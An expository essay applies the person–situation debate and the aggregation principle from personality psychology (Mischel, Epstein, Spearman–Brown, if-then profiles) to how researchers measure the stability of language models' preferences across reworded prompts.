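# Averaging behavior over many occasions as a standard for measuring AI preference stability

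## What was the person–situation debate, and why does it bear on AI preferences?

Personality psychologists average a person's behavior over many occasions to measure how that person typically acts. A single act is a poor guide to the next, since someone who talks a lot at a party may sit silent in a seminar the next morning. Averages of many acts are much steadier. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem when they try to find out what a model prefers, because a model may change its choice when someone rewords the question. Whether averaging also suits models is an open question, and it goes back to a much older argument about people.

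In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave several models pairs of baby names and asked them to choose. They had a model reword the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. Across all 50, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned toward newer names, choosing the one more common among babies born in 2020 in 72 percent of the comparisons. But when the question was "which one would you put first?", it overwhelmingly chose whichever name came earlier in the alphabet. Given Barbara and Olivia, for example, the model would probably choose Olivia under most of the wordings but almost certainly Barbara under the "put first" wording, so it is unclear whether it prefers Olivia.

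"Put first" is arguably a different question, about the order of a list, which would explain why the answers to it differed. That explains less well why "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also sometimes got different answers from the other wordings, and the researchers saw no obvious reason for it.

### Prompts, samples and preferences

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a model. The model uses it to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The result is called a sampled response, and it can differ between runs on the same prompt.

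Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely pieces of text. Suppose a model answering in one word would say Olivia with probability 0.7 and Barbara with probability 0.3 at temperature 1, or odds of 7 to 3. Changing the temperature to T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 they become 49 to 9, and Olivia's probability rises to about 0.84. Close to zero, the model answers Olivia almost every time. It then looks completely decided, although only the way the software draws from it has changed. Blumer and colleagues ran their comparisons at temperature 1.

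Their test items were pairwise choices, in which the model had to pick one of two options. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, give two reasons why researchers turned to this format. It avoids rating scales, which models struggle to use consistently, and it lets the tester swap the options to cancel out any bias toward the one listed first. Some researchers read the answer probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling answers. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this for answers "A" and "B" in one of the tests in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, then averaged over both orders.

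In the thin sense that suits this work, a preference is a tendency to choose one option over another, whether or not anything inside the chooser explains it. A single answer of "Barbara" is therefore consistent with a preference for Olivia, since a model that chooses Olivia 70 percent of the time still chooses Barbara the other 30 percent on the identical prompt. Rewording the prompt causes a bigger problem. If the model chooses Olivia 70 percent of the time under one wording and 5 percent under another, somebody has to decide which wordings count before reporting a single rate.

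Psychologists draw a related distinction between traits and states. A trait is a lasting way in which one person's behavior differs from other people's. A state is how strongly the trait's content shows in someone's behavior at one moment, such as how extraverted they are acting right now. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the book that set off the debate, begins with what psychologists had meant by "trait". Some used the word only as a summary label for stable differences that anyone could observe. Others used it for a concept that psychologists had devised to explain those differences, and many used it for something real inside the person that caused the behavior. The definition above uses "trait" as a summary label, so like the thin sense of preference, it makes no claim about causes.

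### Mischel's review and the quarrel over traits

The person–situation debate, which was most intense in the 1970s and early 1980s, was about whether a person's traits or the situation has more influence on their behavior. Defenders of traits expected relative consistency, which means that people keep roughly the same rank relative to one another across situations. For example, everybody talks less in a seminar than at a party, but the people who talk most at the party should still be among the bigger talkers in the seminar. Psychologists test this with a correlation. Krahé notes in *Personality and Social Psychology* that even defenders of traits rejected absolute consistency, the idea that a person acts the same way everywhere.

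A correlation, written r, compares two sets of scores for the same individuals, here their talkativeness at the party and in the seminar. It runs from +1, where people keep exactly their relative positions, through 0, where the party scores don't help predict the seminar scores, to −1, where the order reverses. r can still be 1 if everyone talks half as much in the seminar, because a change that affects everyone alike doesn't alter r.

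Intermediate values of the correlation r are easier to understand by comparing pairs of people. If scores at the party and in the seminar follow a joint normal distribution, then for two people picked at random, the probability that the one who talked more at the party also talks more in the seminar is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 50 percent at r = 0, about 60 percent at r = .3 and about 63 percent at r = .4.

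Researchers had been finding low correlations between people's behavior in different situations for decades before Mischel collected their results. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie, apparently without risk of being caught. Krahé reports that the correlations between their different measures ranged from about zero to .31. Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp, keeping daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals, and found an average correlation of about .14. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology.

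Mischel's 1968 review drew this evidence together. As William Fleeson (2004) summarizes it in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, behavior in one situation correlated with behavior in another at no more than about .3 to .4. In the 1968 book's most famous passage, Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for a slightly different comparison, the correlation of .20 to .30 that kept appearing between questionnaire scores and measures of some other kind. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the passage and adds that Richard Nisbett later raised the supposed limit to .40. People often confuse the two correlations. For a model whose choices change from prompt to prompt, the relevant one is the correlation between behavior in different situations.

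Critics of traits, known as situationists, concluded from the low ceiling on how well traits predicted behavior that the situation is the main cause of behavior. On this view, calling someone "extraverted" describes very little, because the same person acts introverted about as often. In Fleeson's summary, the situation side held that traits do not exist, though personality might exist in some other form. The person side held that traits exist and largely determine what people do, and that psychologists should get on with identifying them.

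Defenders of traits challenged the inference on several grounds. Gordon Allport had already made one of the better objections in 1937, against Hartshorne and May. A child may lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, because the child gets plenty of pocket money. Hartshorne and May treated both as dishonesty, so a low correlation between them may reflect a difference in how the researchers and the children grouped situations. The same doubt applies to any test that treats two prompts as one question.

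Another objection was that a correlation of .40 is respectable. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* converts it to correct predictions 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That conversion, which adds half of r to one half, is somewhat generous, since the bell-curve calculation above gives 63 percent. The chapter makes a stronger argument by comparing traits with situations. Classic experiments on the power of the situation, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, have effects equivalent to correlations of roughly .36 to .42. A situationist who thinks .40 is too small for traits to matter has to say the same about the situations in those experiments.

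Two later responses reframed the debate. In 1979, Seymour Epstein argued that single acts are poor measures and that averaging many of them reveals stable differences between people. In 2001, Fleeson proposed that psychologists treat a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states, which vary widely around a stable average. On Fleeson's view, the situationists were right that a person's behavior changes from moment to moment, and the trait psychologists were right that it follows stable patterns over time.

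Most of the field has accepted some version of this settlement. Funder writes that "personality traits are real and important" and that the debate ended as a serious scientific conversation decades ago. Some disagreement remains about how well behavior on one occasion predicts behavior on another. According to the Norton chapter for students, the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative person in line at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Fleeson, writing about a party and a seminar, draws the opposite conclusion from correlations of .3 to .4, and those correlations support him when the comparison is between one party and one seminar.

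Mischel never accepted that he denied personality, although he reports that a state licensing examination once gave "Mischel" as the correct answer to a question about which psychologist does not believe in it. He objected to describing people by broad traits without including the situation, and he thought that averaging behavior also left the situation out.

### The parity question

Psychologists concluded that a person who is talkative on Friday and silent on Monday can still have traits. Some researchers who study language models still reason as the situationists did. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which tested a range of models on trade-offs, reports unstable transitions in 45.8 percent of its test combinations and takes this as a sign that current systems "lack unified preference structures". The finding rests on much more than one changed answer, but Epstein and Fleeson taught psychologists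 to distrust this kind of inference from unstable choices to a missing structure.

If human stability appears only in averages, a test that fails a model over one changed answer may demand something that people do not meet either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes a similar point about practical use. People are inconsistent too, and the way a question frames a purchase is known to shift what they say they would pay. The paper argues that a designer who uses a model's judgments in place of people's should ask whether the model departs from a single consistent set of values more than those people do. It recommends testing this by giving people and models the same items.

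Shaw and colleagues explicitly apply the person–situation debate to models. They presented short emotional stories or images with no moral relevance, such as an account of a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. In one small model, the unpleasant stories cut the probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percent on average, even when one action was clearly better. They took the idea from experiments on people, in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made passers-by more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Critics dispute some of those experiments, and Shaw and colleagues take no side.

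If a model's choices vary no more than people's do, that bears on whether the test is fair, but it doesn't show that the model has a preference. A random number generator could match an inconsistent person's score without having any preferences. The comparison with people is also loose, because Mischel's figures come from changes of situation, such as from a party to a seminar, whereas a paraphrase is meant to change only the words. Most people would probably answer a question and its paraphrase the same way a minute apart, and nothing in Mischel's 1968 review suggests otherwise.

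The argument for leniency based on human behavior is therefore strongest when the model's task really changes. Trhlik and colleagues found that asking for the same choice inside a news article or a Reddit post changed models' choices far more than paraphrasing did. Some models are also fairly consistent across paraphrases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models made decisions about clinical cases. Their decisions differed from their usual ones in fewer than 9 percent of trials when a case was reworded, compared with 3 percent when the text stayed identical.

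*Personas Are Not People* (2026), a paper on how language models simulate individuals, writes behavior as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where Y is what someone does on one occasion, τ is that individual's stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. Whether averaging many observations of Y gives a good estimate of τ, and what happens to s(X) when we average, are questions about measurement. They would arise in the same form for people, animals or thermometers.

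The method may not suit language models. People encounter situations in the course of their lives, while a tester writes a model's prompts and can write any kind, in as large a number as the budget allows. Correlating individuals' ranks also requires a population, so it can't be done with a single model.

Even if both of those questions have good answers and the average is very stable, we still need to ask whether it shows a preference, and for what. In the baby-name experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name in 82 percent of comparisons. More prompts would make that estimate more precise, but it would still measure a tendency to choose whichever name comes first, which is no reason to think the model prefers Olivia to Barbara.

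## How can averaging many acts reveal stability that single acts lack?

The aggregation principle holds that an average of many observations measures a lasting tendency better than any one of them does. Epstein took the idea from how psychologists build tests. Nobody would measure intelligence with a single question, because it might suit one person or come at a bad moment for another. In *Lo que he aprendido tras 40 años de investigación en personalidad* (2002), the Spanish translation of a 1997 essay, Epstein recalls thinking that each piece of everyday behavior could count as one question in a much longer test.

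Epstein notes that answers to different questions on most intelligence tests correlate at less than .30 on average, no better than the correlations Mischel found for behavior. The whole test is still reliable because its score combines many answers. Mischel had exempted intelligence from his doubts about broad traits, apparently without noticing that single test questions were no more consistent than single acts.

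### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose we record how many minutes per hour each member of a group talks at social events. We can write a person's score on one evening as X = T + e, where T is the person's stable level and e is the error, meaning everything that moved the score away from T that evening. When the aim is to measure T, even a sensible reaction, such as going quiet because the music is loud, counts as error.

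Suppose the stable level T varies across people with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and the error varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average, and its square, the variance, is easier to calculate with. The variance of the stable levels, V_T, is 36, and the variance of the error, V_e, is 144. On a single evening, circumstances therefore account for four times as much variance as stable differences between people.

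Averaging the scores from k evenings leaves T unchanged, because every score contains the same T, while the errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. How much they cancel depends on whether they are independent, meaning that an unusually talkative evening doesn't help predict how the next one will deviate. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of k errors has a variance of 144k. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k², which leaves 144/k. Over 36 evenings the variance is 4, so the standard deviation of the error drops from 12 minutes to 2.

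The correlation between two single evenings depends on the same quantities. A person's two scores have only T in common, so r = V_T / (V_T + V_e) = 36/180 = .20. Two averages, each over k different evenings, also have only T in common, but they contain less error:

r_k = V_T / (V_T + V_e/k)

Multiplying top and bottom by k, and then dividing both by V_T + V_e, gives the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

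r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Psychologists call r_k the reliability of the average. It is the correlation they should expect with a second average of the same length, taken on other occasions of the same kind. Here it is for two values of r, the correlation between single observations:

| Observations in each average | Reliability if r = .20 | Reliability if r = .05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .05 |
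| 5 | .56 | .21 |
| 10 | .71 | .34 |
| 20 | .83 | .51 |
| 36 | .90 | .65 |
| 171 | .98 | .90 |

With r = .20, averaging over 36 evenings gives a reliability of .90. Most researchers would dismiss a correlation of .05 as too weak, yet averaging over 171 evenings gives the same reliability. In the talking example, r would be .05 if people's stable levels had a standard deviation of only 2.75 minutes and the error stayed at 12. An average's reliability of .90 alone therefore doesn't show whether the underlying tendency is moderate or barely detectable.

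Averaging over more evenings can improve predictions of a single evening only up to a limit. Even a perfect measure of T correlates with one evening's score at only √r, which is about .45 when r is .20 and .22 when r is .05. If the scores follow normal distributions, whichever of two people talks more in the long run will also talk more on a given evening 65 percent of the time when r is .20, and 57 percent of the time when r is .05.

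This matters more for language models than it did for Epstein, because he had to wait a day for each observation, while a tester can collect 171 answers from a model in minutes. With enough prompts, the average will have a high reliability coefficient even if the models being compared differ only slightly in their tendencies. A high coefficient means little unless the researchers also report how many prompts they averaged and how well single prompts correlated.

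The errors may also not be independent. If the errors on any two evenings correlate at c, the error variance of the average over k evenings is V_e × (c + (1 − c)/k), which never falls below c × V_e. With c = .10 in the talking example, at least 14 of the original error variance of 144 would remain, however many evenings were averaged. The reliability coefficient doesn't show this, because an error that recurs in both sets of observations makes the two averages agree and is counted as part of T.

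### Epstein's daily records

Epstein tested the idea on data he had already collected. Participants in a study of everyday emotions had recorded their most satisfying and most upsetting emotional moments every day for 30 days. He correlated Day 1 with Day 2, then the average of Days 1 and 3 with the average of Days 2 and 4, and kept adding days until he was comparing all the odd days with all the even ones. The correlations rose in line with the Spearman–Brown formula, and many passed .80.

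In 1979 he published four studies of this kind, which Krahé summarizes. The first covered a month of self-reported emotions. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the average correlation between Day 1 and Day 2 was .36. The average correlation between the odd-day and even-day averages was .88. The formula, with r = .36 and 15 days in each average, gives .89.

Averaging over more days also made the reliabilities of different measures more similar. Reports of self-punishment on Day 1 and Day 2 correlated at −.04, while reports of discharging tension correlated at .81. Once Epstein averaged over the month, the coefficients mostly lay between .70 and .90. According to the formula, 15-day averages reach those reliabilities with typical single-day correlations of only about .13 to .38, so chance probably had a large effect on both the −.04 and the .81. Someone who looked only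 at the first two days would have concluded that people are completely inconsistent in how they punish themselves and very consistent in how they discharge tension.

The other three studies tested whether the result depended on people describing their own emotions. In one, a peer of each participant recorded that person's impulsive and sociable behavior for 14 days. Another used 12 days of objective measures, including heart rate and borrowing a pencil from the tutor. Stability again rose as Epstein averaged over more days. In the fourth study, he averaged a mix of self-reported and objective measures over 14 days and found that the averages correlated substantially with scores on standard personality questionnaires.

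Epstein used results like these to explain the old ceiling of .30. He argued that questionnaire scores had correlated poorly with behavior because researchers had measured the behavior badly. The √r limit partly supports this argument. If single acts correlate with each other at .20, even a perfect questionnaire could not correlate with one of them above .45, and the limit for a real questionnaire is lower.

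Some of the stability in Epstein's data may have come from something other than personality. Odd and even days alternate, so a week of illness or exams would shift both averages in the same direction. A peer inclined to see a friend as sociable will probably do so on both odd and even days. People who rate their own feelings may also have lasting habits in how they use a rating scale.

In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984), 42 students at the University of Illinois wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks, and they rated their feelings each time. They reported on 3,512 occasions, or about 84 per student. Because the times were random, the reports covered ordinary moments as well as memorable ones. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, but the average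 levels of positive and negative feeling had three-week stabilities of .79 and .81.

To find out how each student used the scale, Diener and Larsen had the students describe what they felt when they marked a 2 or a 4, and two judges rated how intense those descriptions were. A separate questionnaire measured how much each student wanted to make a good impression. When the researchers controlled for these measures statistically, the stability coefficients fell only to .76 and .77. This suggests that, at least for these students, the stability came mostly from their feelings. The averages alone could not have shown this, because they would have looked just as stable if they had mostly reflected a liking for high numbers.

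Averaging didn't make everyone look stable. Epstein computed a separate reliability index for each participant, and for the pleasant emotions it ranged from .13 to .95. Krahé comments that someone with a low index may still behave systematically, following a pattern that changes over time.

### Rereading Hartshorne and May

Hartshorne and May's project, the best-known evidence against traits, also contains a good example of aggregation. It went well beyond its famous honesty tests and included 33 behavioral tests. *Studies in service and self-control* (Hartshorne, May and Maller, 1929), the second volume of results, extended the research from deceit to self-control and "service", the project's term for altruism.

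J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley reexamined these data in 1983. Pairs of tests correlated at only about .20 on average. The original investigators had taken low correlations like these to mean that children learn specific habits for specific situations and have no general trait of honesty or altruism. Rushton and his coauthors objected that this conclusion relied on looking at the tests one at a time. A battery of five altruism tests, scored together, correlated .61 with the children's reputation for altruism among teachers and classmates.

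The .61 came from the original reports, and Rushton and his coauthors argued that it was the better number to judge by. The formula accounts for much of the gap between the two figures. Five tests that correlate at .20 have a combined reliability of .56, and the correlation between their average and an outside measure grows with the square root of the average's reliability. On those assumptions, a single altruism test would have correlated about .61 × √(.20/.56), or .37, with reputation.

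A reputation is also a kind of average, which teachers and classmates form over months from far more occasions than any investigator could arrange. Because the tests recorded what the children did, a teacher's fondness for a particular child can't explain the agreement. Rushton and his coauthors thought the lesson applied well beyond this project. Krahé reports that they blamed studies with too few measurements for the weak links psychologists kept finding between attitudes or traits and behavior, including between moral judgment and altruistic acts.

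Hartshorne and May were right that a child's conduct on one test was a poor guide to the next. But children could still have general differences in honesty or altruism, because a correlation of .20 between tests is what we would see if they had such differences and each test also contained a lot of error. If every pair of tests correlated at .20, an average over all 33 would have a reliability of .89. Epstein can therefore describe behavior, without contradiction, as specific at the level of the item and general at the level of the aggregate.

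Whether the average or the single act matters depends on the prediction. A child's average behavior is not much help in predicting whether the child will cheat on Friday's spelling test, but it is much more useful to a teacher deciding which pupil should look after the class money for a year. The textbook chapter from W. W. Norton argues that people who call somebody friendly or conscientious usually have the long run in mind, as they do when they choose a roommate or an employee.

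### What to average over

Researchers can average over more than days and tests. In a 1983 paper, Epstein listed stimuli, situations, occasions, judges, items of behavior and subjects, and wrote that averaging over each can reduce the error from relying on an unrepresentative one. For instance, averaging over judges reduces the effect of one lenient observer, which more days with the same observer would not do. Krahé gives similar examples for the others. Repeating a session on other days reduces the influence of a noisy room or an experimenter's bad mood. A psychologist who studies the effects of failure only by making people fail at anagrams needs to try other tasks to find out whether the results are specific to anagrams.

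Averaging over subjects serves a different purpose. It helps an experimenter learn how a situation affects people in general, but it removes the differences between individuals that someone studying one person needs to see. Epstein therefore chose what to average over based on the research question. A researcher studying individuals averages over situations instead, and one studying how people and situations interact averages over groups of similar people in groups of similar situations.

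He also applied the argument to laboratory experiments, which usually observe behavior in one situation on one occasion. Psychologists wouldn't generalize from a single person to everybody, and he saw no better reason to generalize from a single situation. If behavior is as sensitive to circumstances as the situationists believed, many of their own experimental results should fail to replicate. Testing a language model's preferences with one wording of one question has the same weakness, which adding more people or models doesn't fix.

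However, Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation loses information and can lower both reliability and validity (how well a score measures what it is meant to measure). For example, someone who talks freely to friends and hardly at all to strangers may get the same average as someone who does the reverse.

The loss of reliability is more surprising, but it can happen when the observations don't all contain the same T. The Spearman–Brown formula, in which extra observations always help as long as r is positive, assumes that they do. If a measure with a reliability of .80 is added to a second measure that is pure noise and has the same variance, the stable variance stays the same but the total variance doubles, so the combined score has a reliability of .40. The correlation with any outside criterion also shrinks by a factor of √2, for example from .50 to .35. Averaging the two measures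 instead of summing them gives the same reliability and correlations.

David Buss and Kenneth Craik showed in 1980 how much the choice of acts can matter. As Krahé describes their study, they collected 100 dominant acts and had 79 judges rate how typical of dominance each was. New participants then reported which of the acts they had performed and how often, and filled in questionnaires about dominance. The questionnaire scores correlated at only about .10 to .20 with single acts. When Buss and Craik combined the 25 most typical acts, the correlations for two standard questionnaires ranged from .31 to .67. The correlations fell steadily for sets of less typical acts. The set of least typical acts also contained 25, so the number of acts doesn't explain the decline. The participants reported their acts from memory, though, and people who think of themselves as dominant may remember more dominant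 acts.

A 1982 study of children by the psychologist D. S. Moskowitz avoids that problem. Moskowitz recorded five kinds of dominant behavior, such as giving commands, and five kinds of dependent behavior, such as seeking help, over eight weeks. Scores for each behavior were much more stable over time when Moskowitz averaged all eight weeks instead of using one. For dominance, a combination of four of the behaviors predicted the fifth better than single behaviors did. The dependent behaviors were only weakly related to one another, even as eight-week averages. Combining them into one dependency score could still produce a stable score, since each part was stable, but it wouldn't describe a single tendency.

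In the same year, Monson and colleagues questioned why combined acts correlate better with traits than single acts do. They suspected that the improvement came less from the canceling of errors than from the greater chance that a large set includes at least one act the trait predicts well. They showed that once a set contained such an act, adding others did not raise the correlation. They wanted researchers to look for the conditions that make single acts predictable instead of relying on averages. Their result doesn't contradict the Spearman–Brown formula, which treats all observations as equally good, but it shows that choosing acts well can help more than adding more of them.

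Mischel and his colleague Philip Peake made the more basic objection that averaging over situations hides important differences between them. Epstein thought they had misread him. He replied that researchers can average as broadly or as narrowly as their purpose requires, and that averaging many occasions of a single situation is just as legitimate as averaging over a representative sample of everyday situations. He found it ironic to be accused of ignoring situations, since he had recommended averaging because single acts depend on them so much.

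## What does an average over situations leave out?

People can behave stably over time without behaving consistently across situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates the difference with temperance. Someone who eats moderately at restaurants month after month shows temporal stability, because the kind of situation stays the same. To show cross-situational consistency, the same person would also have to eat moderately at home and at airports, and drink moderately too.

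Epstein's comparisons of odd and even days measured stability. Both sets of days presumably contained a similar mix of lectures, meals and evenings with friends, so his high correlations show that people kept their rank from one set of ordinary days to the other. They don't show whether the people who were most sociable with friends were also the most sociable at work. Mischel and Peake argued this point in 1982, starting an exchange of papers that continued until at least 1985.

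### Repeating a situation and changing it

Simple arithmetic explains much of the disagreement. We can write a student's conscientiousness in one situation on one occasion as X = T + S + e. T is still the student's general level. S is how far the student's usual behavior in this kind of situation departs from T, after we subtract the situation's effect on everybody. A student who is always punctual for class but never tidies a shared room has a high S in the classroom and a low S in the dormitory. The remaining error, e, changes from one occasion to the next.

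Suppose T has a variance of 1 across students, S a variance of 4 and e a variance of 15, all independent of one another. Two occasions in the classroom share both T and the classroom S, so they correlate at (1 + 4)/20, or .25. An occasion in the classroom and one in the dormitory share only T, so they correlate at 1/20, or .05. Averaging over 15 occasions in each place cuts the variance of e from 15 to 1 but leaves the variance of S at 4, because each student's S is the same on every occasion in a given place.

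| Occasions averaged in each situation | Correlation within one situation | Correlation between two situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .05 |
| 15 | .83 | .17 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .20 |

The correlation between the two places will never exceed .20, however many more times we watch these students there. To reduce the influence of S, we have to average over different situations. If we observe the students 15 times in each of 20 situations, their averages will correlate at .80 with their averages over 20 other situations. But a student's rank in any one of the 40 situations would still barely predict their rank in any other.

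### The Carleton College study

Mischel and Peake looked for this pattern in the conscientiousness and friendliness of 63 Carleton College students. Undergraduates there had already told them which behaviors counted as conscientious and where to look for them. The researchers then sampled conscientiousness repeatedly over a semester, in places such as the classroom, dormitory and library. Asking undergraduates partly addressed Allport's old complaint that researchers and the people they study may group situations differently, although an individual student could still have disagreed with the list.

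Krahé reports that averaging over occasions significantly raised the temporal stability of the students' behavior but did not raise its cross-situational consistency comparably. Mischel recalls that the same person might be higher than most people on a trait in some situations and distinctly lower than most in others. He and Peake concluded that the case for averaging holds for stability but not for consistency.

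Epstein, who replied in *The stability of confusion* (1983), had recommended averaging over situations as well as occasions. In the example above, he could argue that the .17 comes from comparing just one test question with another, and that the .80 is the fairer measure of a broad tendency.

In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) accept that if correlations between situations are above zero on average, averages over enough situations will correlate very highly. They think this shows that people differ overall, which is useful to know and perhaps the best thing to ask about first. But they object that the method treats everything in S as error. They compare using it to studying only climate in meteorology. A meteorologist who did that could correctly predict that San Francisco will be cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but would learn little about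 the processes that change the weather from day to day.

The two sides also disagreed about what the Carleton data showed. James Conley in 1984 and Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson in 1985 reanalyzed the data and found substantially higher consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Krahé sides with the reanalyses, concluding that averaging can improve the evidence for consistency as well as for stability. The Carleton study is therefore weak evidence for any particular estimate of how consistent people are, but its distinction between repeating a situation and changing it doesn't depend on that estimate.

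### Which responses carry over?

Consistency also depends heavily on what we measure. The students in Diener and Larsen's study, who rated their feelings whenever an alarm went off, also noted what they were doing and whether they were with other people. The researchers could therefore average each student's reports separately for different kinds of situation, with between 19 and 57 reports in a typical average. These are some of the correlations between those averages:

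| Response | Social vs. alone | Novel vs. typical | Work vs. recreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .92 | .96 | .97 |
| Negative feelings | .70 | .80 | .74 |
| Positive feelings | .58 | .67 | .70 |
| Physical activity | .11 | .58 | .47 |
| Productivity | .29 | .56 | .16 |
| Sociability | .10 | .15 | .01 |

Students who were more satisfied with their lives when alone were almost always more satisfied in company too. That isn't very surprising, because a judgment about one's whole life is unlikely to change much from one setting to another. Life satisfaction was also the only response that was consistent between single occasions, with estimated correlations of .44 to .70. For the 11 other responses that Diener and Larsen tabulated, most of the single-occasion estimates were below .10.

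Productivity fits Mischel and Peake's account well. Diener and Larsen compared the first three weeks with the last three and corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement. Students' ratings of how productive they felt had a stability of .75 at work and .69 during recreation, yet the corrected correlation between work and recreation was only .19. Students largely kept their rank within each kind of situation, but their rank at work was a poor predictor of their rank during recreation.

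Sociability, by contrast, had a three-week stability of only .34 across all situations, so the students' ranks shifted over time as well as between situations. Across the study's 32 ratings, responses that were more stable over time also tended to be more consistent across situations, with a correlation of .81. This counts against treating stability as common and consistency as rare. Diener and Larsen suggest that some responses depend more on the person and others more on the surroundings, which would affect both measures.

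The choice of situations matters too. Physical activity correlated at .58 between novel and typical situations but at .11 between being in company and being alone. Diener and Larsen deliberately chose contrasting situations, which tends to lower the correlations. They also relied on students' self-reports, even for physical activity, so their figures don't show how consistent an observer would have found the same students. They recommended studying what makes people more or less consistent instead of debating whether people are consistent.

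### If-then profiles

If people behave stably within each kind of situation but change rank from one kind to another, the pattern of their changes must also be fairly stable. Mischel and Shoda call this pattern an if-then profile. For example, a girl shouts if another child teases her and goes quiet if an adult tells her off. On this view, S describes the girl as much as T does, and a psychologist who averages it away leaves out part of her personality.

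Mischel, Shoda and Jack Wright tested the idea at a summer camp, the same kind of setting Newcomb had used to test consistency more than half a century earlier. Their camp was a residential treatment program for children aged 7 to 13 with behavior problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

The researchers first had to decide what counted as a situation. Newcomb, like Hartshorne and May, had mostly used places and activities, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. A profile built on those would say little about how a child behaves anywhere else. So the camp researchers asked children and staff to describe particular campers and collected the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether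 it involved an adult or another child. From these features the researchers chose five situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult punished the child with time out from the group's activity

For each situation, the researchers measured how often a child was, say, verbally aggressive, and expressed this as the number of standard deviations above or below the average child in that situation. This removed the tendency of nearly all children to be more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then split the encounters into two non-overlapping sets, computed a five-score profile from each, and correlated the child's two profiles. The child's overall level doesn't affect this correlation, because adding the same amount to all five scores leaves it unchanged.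 If behavior depended only on the child's overall level, the situation's usual effect and chance, the correlations would average about zero.

The correlations between each child's two profiles averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk, all significantly above zero. Child 9, whose two profiles correlated at .89, was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult gave a warning but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, after a friendly approach. The researchers could not calculate a figure for physical aggression because only one child all summer responded to an adult's praise by being physically aggressive.

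Mischel and Shoda also report a harder test using only the three unpleasant situations. The average correlations for verbal aggression and compliance stayed about as high, at .48 and .45. The correlations for whining and prosocial talk fell to .08 and .20 and were no longer distinguishable from zero. The evidence for profiles is therefore fairly good for some behaviors and weak for others.

A correlation over three or five points is very imprecise, so any one child's figure is weak evidence, and the averages across children are better. But these children were in treatment for aggression, and office workers, for example, may not have equally distinct profiles. The result also depends on Epstein's principle, because each point in a profile is an average over many encounters of one kind, which is the narrow sort of averaging he had defended.

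The Carleton data provide some evidence from adults. In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed that people who call themselves consistent on a trait really are, but that overall correlations hide this by including everyone else. Krahé reports that later studies gave the idea only weak support. At Carleton, students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the data, the profiles of the self-described consistent group had an average stability near .5, compared with a trivial figure for the rest. Perhaps people who say "I'm always like that" mean that they always react the same way to the same thing. The finding is only suggestive, because it comes from a reanalysis of old data on 63 people.

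### What would produce a profile?

Mischel and Shoda's theory, the cognitive-affective system theory, tries to explain how one unchanging personality could produce such different behavior. It describes a person as a network of mental units, of five kinds:

- encodings, or the categories in which someone sees people and events
- expectancies and beliefs, including beliefs about what an action will lead to
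- affects, meaning emotions and bodily reactions
- goals and values
- competencies and plans for carrying out an action or controlling oneself

A feature of a situation activates some units, which activate or inhibit others until the person does something. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units connect. Suppose a boy tends to see teasing as humiliation, which makes him angry. He believes teasers stop when someone fights back, so he shouts an insult. An adult's warning activates a different part of the same network, perhaps a fear of being sent home, which inhibits his anger. Another boy might associate adults with unfair treatment and see teasing as a game. Each boy's behavior can vary from hour to hour without any change in his network.

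In this theory, the average level of aggression and the profile both come from the same network, so T is not a separate cause that S disturbs. The camp results are consistent with the theory but don't test much of it, because many different mechanisms could produce recurring patterns of behavior. With five kinds of unit and no fixed limit on the connections between them, the theory could fit almost any profile after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to measure a person's encodings or beliefs separately and predict the profile in advance.

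### Two children with the same average

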